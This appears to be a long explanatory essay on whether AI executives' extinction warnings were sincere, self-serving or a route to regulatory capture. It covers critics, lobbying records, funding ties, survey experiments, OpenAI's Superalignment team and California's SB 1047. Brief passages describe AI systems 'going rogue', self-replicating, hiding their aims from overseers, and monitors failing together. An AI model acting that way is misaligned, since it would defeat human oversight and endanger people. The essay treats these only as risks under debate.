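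Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* summarises a book in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case. They regard stories of doom as an especially clever kind of hype because these stories credit the machines with extraordinary powers and cast their makers as heroes. The futurist Daniel Jeffries thought the signatories of the 2023 statement were promoting themselves rather than a product. According to InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, he called the statement "a status game" and said that signing it "costs nothing".

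The dates are evidence against the simplest version of this argument, that developers gave warnings to sell their products. Legg gave his odds of extinction in 2011 and Altman published his blog posts in early 2015, when neither had an AI product to sell. But founders need investors even before they have customers, and a warning might help attract them. DeepMind had no product when Hassabis warned Musk that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars, and Musk soon put money into the company.

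At the end of 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in The Obsolete Newsletter that if fear of extinction helped to sell AI, the leaders of the biggest technology firms should have been spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all of them had done very well since ChatGPT came out. Yet he found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology firm who had explicitly said that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

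Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought the warnings were bad for business. Lovely cites a book by the reporter Cade Metz, which says Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his remarks. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Other evidence from 2023 makes the industry look less uniform. In June, Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that these chief executives feared it could happen in five to ten years. In November, Fortune (2023) counted Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, among "a minority of tech execs" who dismissed the threat. These reports cover a wider group than Lovely's list, and they weaken any claim that business leaders as a whole played the danger down. But they give little support to the marketing explanation, because most chief executives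 sell something other than AI.

The explanation works better for a young company that needs billions of dollars and has little to show investors except what its technology might become. A reader of Lovely's article pointed out that OpenAI began as a safety organisation, and argued that Altman behaved just like someone who stirs up fear to win funding and drops the subject once reassurance is more profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this might have happened, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. Altman's tone did soften as OpenAI grew, which suggests that alarm was of little use in selling ChatGPT to the public. Bender was still making the charge of fear-mongering to the BBC in 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

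### LeCun and Meta on regulatory capture

On 29 October 2023, days before a British summit on AI safety, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (posts reproduced by DailyAI). He feared that regulation would end open-source AI, which in this dispute means models that developers publish for anyone to download, run and alter. If that happened, he wrote, a few companies on the American west coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees. He also blamed the leading companies' "superiority complex", meaning their belief that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely (The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*).

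LeCun wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like a driving assistant, but he opposed limits on research and on the computing power a developer may use.

Yann LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that the danger itself was "preposterous". He argued that the wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, and that evolution gave it to humans because they are a social species. People will set the goals of AI systems, he said, and have no reason to build in a desire for power. If somebody does build a bad system, he expected better ones to stop it, as police stop criminals. He also thought human-level AI was a long way off. He said that large language models could not really reason or plan, and calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as the text used to train such a model.

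The first of these reasons does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not assume that machines like power. The second assumes that developers can give a system exactly the goals they intend, which people who worry about alignment doubt. LeCun's view of language models also looks weaker now, because AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad eighteen months after the interview.

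Clegg made a similar argument for the company in July 2023, when he told the BBC that many warnings of existential threats concerned "models that don't currently exist" and that today's were "quite stupid" (Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*). He was defending Meta's decision to make its new model, Llama 2, free to the public. Meta therefore had a commercial interest on the other side of the question, since rules that treat a published model as a hazard would hurt a company that gives its models away and might benefit one that keeps its models private. By the end of the year, The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported that both camps were lobbying hard for rules that suited them.

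### Ng's "ladder"

Ng co-founded Google's Brain research group and taught Altman at Stanford. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source models (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). He thought the fear could lead governments to "impose burdensome licensing requirements", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

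In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, Ng gave the US Senate a fuller version of his argument. He wrote that large companies wanted licences and reporting duties that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, that non-profit organisations could raise money to fight phantoms of their own making, and that individuals could earn speaking fees. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI, not the underlying technology. An electric motor can drive a blender or a weapon, he wrote, so it makes sense to regulate weapons but not powerful motors. The comparison holds for misuse but is less helpful against the fear of losing control of AI, because an AI agent, unlike a motor, chooses its next step.

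Ng's position was more generous than the headlines suggested. He wrote in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that he did not doubt the sincerity of many worried people. In his later letter he acknowledged that motives are hard to guess and said he preferred to argue about what a policy would do. He too had a stake in the outcome, since he called himself "strongly pro open source" and runs a fund that backs AI start-ups.

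Hinton answered Ng on X by saying that a conspiracy by large technology companies to spread fear of extinction would not explain why he had left Google to speak freely about the risk. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to lock up AI research. He was accusing the executives of self-interest but his two fellow Turing Award winners only of naivety. Hinton mocked LeCun's remedy, which was to open-source AI: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. He also denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture, though he would presumably have denied it even if it were true.

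### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The best evidence on regulatory capture is what a company asks of the people writing a law. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) provides such evidence, using documents Perrigo obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. TIME published it on 20 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement.

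The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, placed its strictest duties on "high risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. The Commission's record notes their concern that the law would put general-purpose systems in the high-risk class. In September the company followed up with a seven-page paper, which made several requests:

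- The law should not treat a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 as high risk in itself, though someone might use it for a high-risk purpose.
- Legislators should drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought that labelling the output would be enough.
- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.
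- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI disliked and created a separate category for powerful general models, with fewer duties. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents cannot show how much of the result was due to OpenAI. The company replied that it had given its views at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

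In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that could license powerful systems. A few days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a remark he soon withdrew. Altman called for strict rules in Washington when there was no bill there to amend, but OpenAI had sought to lighten the bill that already existed in Brussels. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but rejected proposals to make those measures a legal minimum.

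The record fits a form of capture in which a company wins goodwill by supporting regulation in general and then weakens the law that would apply to it. It does not fit Ng's account, in which companies seek heavy rules to shut out small competitors, because the high-risk class would have served OpenAI well for that purpose. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts, defines capture broadly enough to include both forms. It counts any case in which industry influence produces policy that harms the public interest, and a law can do so by being too weak as well as too strict.

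OpenAI's two positions are arguably consistent. Its lobbying in Brussels concerned GPT-3 in schools and offices, while the licences were for much more capable systems. Someone who feared superintelligence but thought GPT-3 fairly harmless could honestly take both positions. The lobbying therefore shows that OpenAI defended its commercial interests when the issue was present harms, but it provides little evidence about whether Altman feared extinction.

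His licensing proposal would have affected competitors unequally. OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that weaker models should need no licence or audit, which would have exempted an ordinary start-up. Meta would have had more difficulty complying if its free models had become strong enough to need a licence, since a regulator can order a company to switch off its own service but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lazar and colleagues had this sort of advantage in mind when they warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". The same suspicion returned in July 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all backed regulation (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

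### The ethics researchers' objection

The best-known advocates of the distraction argument are researchers who studied the harms of AI long before ChatGPT. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. The pause letter cited it two years later, and they objected.

In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with a few of the letter's requests, such as marking synthetic images and text, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said the letter did not address harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took other people's data, synthetic media spread oppression and polluted public information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They blamed the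 letter's priorities on what they called a dangerous ideology, longtermism, which holds that influencing the distant future is among the most important moral tasks.

Their main argument was that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." In their view, the phrase "powerful digital minds" suggests that a machine does the harm, when a company chose to build and sell it. They wanted laws to make companies document their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce. They also wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, including migrants under automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

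Hanna and Bender answered the extinction statement in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They named wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care as the real threat. They argued that company laboratories used pseudoscientific reports and the phrase "existential risk" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They also wrote that language models were like enormous Magic 8 Balls and could not reason. The mathematics results of 2025 count against the claim that models cannot reason, but the harms Hanna and Bender listed do not depend on it, since police can arrest the wrong person whether the system they use is good or bad.

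The ethics researchers described distraction as both a motive for the warnings and an effect of them. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because executives might talk about extinction to keep regulators away from copyright and fail, or they might speak honestly and still draw attention away from other issues. The argument that extinction risk is a distraction was also useful to some companies. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, told an interviewer before the British summit that existential risk was "a distraction" from more tangible dangers such as misinformation.

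### Testing the distraction argument

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect ordinary people, using three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

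The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. The first group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

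The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
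| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI capable of catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The seventh, in the second study, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That drop did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one from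 each category. In all groups of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

The paper's title goes further than these results. The experiments found no consistent distraction, but that doesn't prove there is none. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments didn't test the effect of years of coverage.

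A more serious limit is that participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. A parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. Ng's version of the argument was about this kind of scarcity. He told the Senate that leaders in Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" for AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms harder to see.

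In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of extinction warnings on investment and law. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. On law, they noted that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They added that talking about extinction to avoid regulation would be a gamble for a company, because frightened politicians might regulate more.

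These examples show that lawmakers did not abandon present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The Senate hearing of May 2023 is also evidence against a strong distraction effect. Senators spent most of it on jobs, elections and copyright, even though one of them had read aloud Altman's sentence about the end of humanity. The British summit that November gives the critics more support. Swoboda and colleagues concede that it emphasised existential risk, but argue that this was natural for an international meeting, much as a climate summit discusses warming before air pollution. One of those colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is partly a reply from the people the distraction argument accuses.

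### Who paid for the warnings

Critics also asked who had paid for the campaign. Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter set out priorities and a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). One of those supporters was Musk, whose foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk signed the letter and started an AI company in the same year, so a pause would have held back his competitors while he caught up. But he had been warning about AI since 2014, and he had given the institute $10 million in 2015, when he had no AI company of that kind.

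Open Philanthropy funded both a campaign group, the Center for AI Safety, and a developer, OpenAI. It promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, years before its grants to the Center, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round alongside Jaan Tallinn.

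Gebru and colleagues saw a similar problem in universities, where they thought many AI academics depended on Silicon Valley for money. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies were using to promote their products. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article in which critics said claims about existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research".

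The donations explain why campaigners and developers shared so many ideas. A few rich people who feared AI funded research on the danger and also invested in companies they hoped would be careful. This is a conflict of interest, because a campaigner may hesitate to attack a company in which a donor owns shares. But most of the money came from people who already believed AI was dangerous, and it does not show that the companies paid for the warnings. The campaigns also did not always suit the donors' investments. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter asked Anthropic, among others, to stop training stronger models.

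When accused of neglecting present harms, people who worry about extinction replied that the two concerns are compatible. *Can Humanity Survive AI* cites Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the 2023 statement and had also researched ways to reveal and reduce bias in AI systems. Lovely added that a conflict of interest does not discredit a claim, and that many of the most worried people had none.

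### Sincerity, mixed motives and truth

The case for sincere belief rests mainly on what people said in private, especially in the emails from OpenAI's founding and at Hassabis's lunch with Musk. Lovely asked an employee at one of the leading companies whether the founders took extinction risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed it "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings", said the concern was usually genuine. This is the account of one anonymous person with a reason to think well of colleagues, but it is consistent with the emails.

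A developer could believe these warnings and still keep building AI, so continued development is weaker evidence of insincerity than Lazar and colleagues implied. Altman had decided by May 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and anyone who believes this will expect another company to take the lead if one halts. But this reasoning would excuse almost anything a developer did, so a developer's own account of it is poor evidence of sincerity.

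Ng described how sincere and selfish motives can grow together. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receives attention or praise, and says something stronger the next time. After a while, the person keeps going out of a wish to be consistent. Ng meant this as a criticism of people who warn about extinction, but it applies equally to an executive whom investors and customers reward for optimism. Altman could have believed his 2015 posts, enjoyed the standing that such warnings gave OpenAI, and found by 2024 that he was less worried. He may have had several motives, and may not know how much each one mattered.

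An honest warning can still be wrong. Ng recommended judging the claim by listing the steps that a catastrophe would need, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them. As an illustration he gave a 0.1 per cent chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1 per cent chance that no other leading system raises the alarm or stops it, and a 1 per cent chance that it gains the means to kill everyone:

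0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million over a century

The second of Ng's three steps is the most doubtful. If developers train their systems in similar ways, the systems may share a flaw, and those meant to detect a failure could fail at the same time as the one that goes wrong. Giving each step a probability of 10 per cent produces a result of one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's figure. Ng called his assumptions debatable and asked the government to pay for a more careful study. Carlsmith's six-step argument also multiplies probabilities, and its result depends just as heavily on the numbers used.

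## June 2023 to 2025: official texts, staff letters and a change of tone

The company leaders had signed the 2023 extinction statement as individuals. Five weeks later, on 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave a similar warning in its own name. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and said that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction." OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and admitted that it had no way to control such a system or keep it from "going rogue".

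By writing "could", OpenAI acknowledged only that extinction was possible, which is the weakest form of acknowledgement. But it also promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to making superintelligence safe, over four years. The signatories of the 2023 statement had not promised to give anything up.

OpenAI usually trained models to behave well by having people judge their answers, but people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The new team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research and run it on a vast scale. Other AI systems would help grade its work, and automated tools would search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests caught them. Nate Soares had criticised this approach in February for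 relying on well-aligned early systems.

### From the White House to Seoul

Governments took up the subject over the next ten months, in milder words.

| Text | Worst harm it names | Strongest undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | National security threats, including biological weapons | Companies will test new models before major releases |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Countries will study the risks together |
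| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks" that a company deems "intolerable" | Companies will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough |

Seven companies made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, which OpenAI also published on its own site, comes closest to mentioning loss of control when it lists whether a model can "self-replicate" among the things to test for. The next item on the list is bias and discrimination. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released. They do not mention extinction, so Meta could join even though none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement. The Biden administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations in its introduction, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence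 companies to manage the risks* (2023).

Two European leaders did repeat the word "extinction". Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read out the whole extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, and used it to argue for an international panel on AI like the one that reports on climate science. Rishi Sunak quoted it six weeks later in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), but placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He announced a government institute to test AI models, and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

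Sunak then hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) attributes the possible catastrophe to deliberate misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase refers to the central fear of people who worry about extinction, but a reader new to the subject could easily miss it. The declaration also gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh particularly praised in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Both the United States and China agreed to the text. A sentence about extinction would probably have lost the support of some of the other countries, and the declaration did not require any government to do anything it was not already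 willing to do.

In Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies made stronger commitments. Each company would decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, publish its thresholds, and check how close its models were to crossing them. "In the extreme", according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. This conditional promise to give up a product is the most demanding kind of acknowledgement, although the text does not mention extinction.

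The condition is weak because companies set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judged for themselves whether they had crossed them. They could also change their approach if they explained why. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. The next day, ministers from 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government. Several of the companies, including China's Zhipu, had not published a safety framework by the February 2025 deadline.

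### The end of the Superalignment team

On the day of the Seoul announcement, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that OpenAI had broken up the Superalignment team and never given it the promised computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it had received nothing close to 20 per cent. OpenAI's leaders had also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

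The trouble worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of the chips, although one of Kahn's sources said the shortages had existed from the start. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and Leike followed two days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. It said it was integrating their work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

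It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge would come to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company's total grew to 200 units in the second year, that year's 5 units would be 2.5 per cent of it. OpenAI could also have provided most of the computing power in the final year. The announcement had also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the new team alone, which was the "chief" bet among many.

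That summer, OpenAI interpreted its 20 per cent computing promise more broadly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told five senators that the company would keep the promise, NDTV reported. Altman described the computing power as going to safety efforts across the whole company. The original promise concerned superintelligence, but safety in general includes work on current products, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. OpenAI published no figures that would show whether it kept either version of the promise.

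An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes a little too far. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model", and a company might sincerely prefer, as they did, testing models in development to theoretical work on future ones. The episode is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because a team working on extinction risk lost out to other uses of chips when they were scarce. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

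### "A Right to Warn"

People who left OpenAI found it hard to explain why. In its exit agreement, the company forbade them to criticise it or to mention this ban, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed", and would fix it. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares.

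On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Leike resigned, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The seven named signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly, and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

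The signatories warned of deeper inequality, of misinformation, and of people losing control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that companies knew more about these dangers than they had to tell anyone, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report crimes. Most of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

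- Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding earned shares.
- Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
- Companies would let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

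OpenAI had already begun to accept the first. The last would require much more, since an employee could misjudge a danger and give a competitor valuable information. The signatories tried to meet this objection by agreeing that staff should use the anonymous route first, once an adequate one existed.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also cites the companies' own warnings as support. An annotated version quotes OpenAI's promise to act as if the risks were existential, Anthropic's statement that the consequences "could be dire", and a Google DeepMind text about models that take harmful actions nobody intended. None of these passages contains the word "extinction". OpenAI's Superalignment announcement would have been a better source, but by then the team behind it no longer existed.

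OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety staff. In a longer statement to Android Authority (2024), it promised to keep talking to governments and civil society. It did not say whether it accepted the four principles, and its hotline was not the independent outside body that staff had requested. Google DeepMind made no immediate comment to Axios.

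### California's SB 1047

That summer a bill in California, SB 1047, tested whether companies that had warned of extinction would support a binding law. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it, and an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety was among its sponsors. McKay explains in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* that it covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, and the state could sue them over catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not require a licence, so in that respect it was less strict than the licensing agency Altman had requested from the US Senate in 2023.

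| Company | Had its leaders signed the 2023 statement? | Position in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs, after amendments |
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed |
| Google | The heads of Google DeepMind, but not Google's chief executive | Raised concerns |
| Meta | No | Raised concerns |
| xAI | Not Musk | Musk thought California should probably pass it |

Anthropic had first offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic's requests included dropping a proposed state division for frontier models, removing references to criminal penalties, and allowing penalties only when a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Legislators accepted many of these changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved",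 but that it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs.

Penalties after the fact can deter carelessness that might cost a company money, but not carelessness that might cause extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The bill's exception for imminent risk partly closes this gap if officials notice the danger in time. Anthropic was thus the most supportive of the bill among the three companies whose leaders had signed the 2023 statement, but it also helped to weaken the bill in the way that matters most for extinction risk.

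On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate AI, and that the state law would slow innovation and drive talent away. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Congress was not close to passing a national AI law, so anyone who preferred one was in practice choosing no law for the time being, although a single law would be simpler to follow than 50 state laws. Meta complained that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint.

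Some objections came from outside the AI industry. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had withheld some from Europe. She also thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes, and feared it would harm developers who publish their models openly. After the bill was amended, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged more "flexibility and clarity" in a second letter, but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

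The fear about open models had the most substance. A developer cannot stop people from altering a model they have downloaded, and a company might stop publishing models if it were held responsible for those changes and how they were used. The threat to incorporate elsewhere was weaker, since the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm with many AI holdings, argued more broadly that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's position.

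More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill, so not all staff shared their companies' official positions. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a rule based on a model's cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a "false sense of security". A cost threshold can miss such models, but the alternative is to regulate far more companies.

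### How the leaders' tone changed

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he asked it for a licensing agency. He now said that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch". Most of the hearing concerned energy, chips and competition with China.

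The table compares his statements with those of other industry figures. Most of the quotations come from a list kept by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The group has a reason to collect alarming remarks and leave out reassuring ones, so its list is better evidence of continued warnings than of declining concern.

| Speaker and subject | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Altman on regulation | May 2023: a federal agency should license powerful systems | May 2025: approval before release would be "disastrous" |
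| Altman on superintelligence | January 2023: the bad case is "lights out for all of us" | June 2025: its approach is "much less weird than it seems like it should be" |
| Amodei on catastrophe | October 2023: a chance of 10 to 25 per cent | September 2025: a 25 per cent chance |
| Musk on AI's power | November 2023: "the most disruptive force in history" | February 2025: "only 20% chance of annihilation" |
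| David Sacks, an investor and later White House AI adviser | November 2023: AGI is "a potential successor species" | October 2025: Anthropic is engaged in "fear-mongering" |

Altman's tone had begun to change well before the second hearing. In an interview shortly before his dismissal in November 2023, he said that he did not think everyone would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". In an essay in September 2024, the only specific harm he described was disruption to jobs. But when he was asked in an October 2025 interview whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to the existence of mankind, he answered "Yes." A one-word answer is weak evidence, but it suggests that he had not completely changed his mind.

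Amodei continued to give a number. His 2023 range was for the chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", whether because a model went wrong by itself or because people or countries misused AI or fought over it. In 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. These figures do not show that he had become more worried, since 25 per cent was already the top of his range and the second outcome is even vaguer than the first. Neither is an estimate of extinction. He too wanted to sound less gloomy, and in October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end, but he did not lower his published estimate.

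Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had not signed the 2023 statement, but in June 2025 he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because he expected humanity to unite against the danger if it became large enough. That depends on people recognising the danger while they can still act, and a system that hid its aims, as Bostrom feared one might, would give them no warning.

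### Why Altman changed his message

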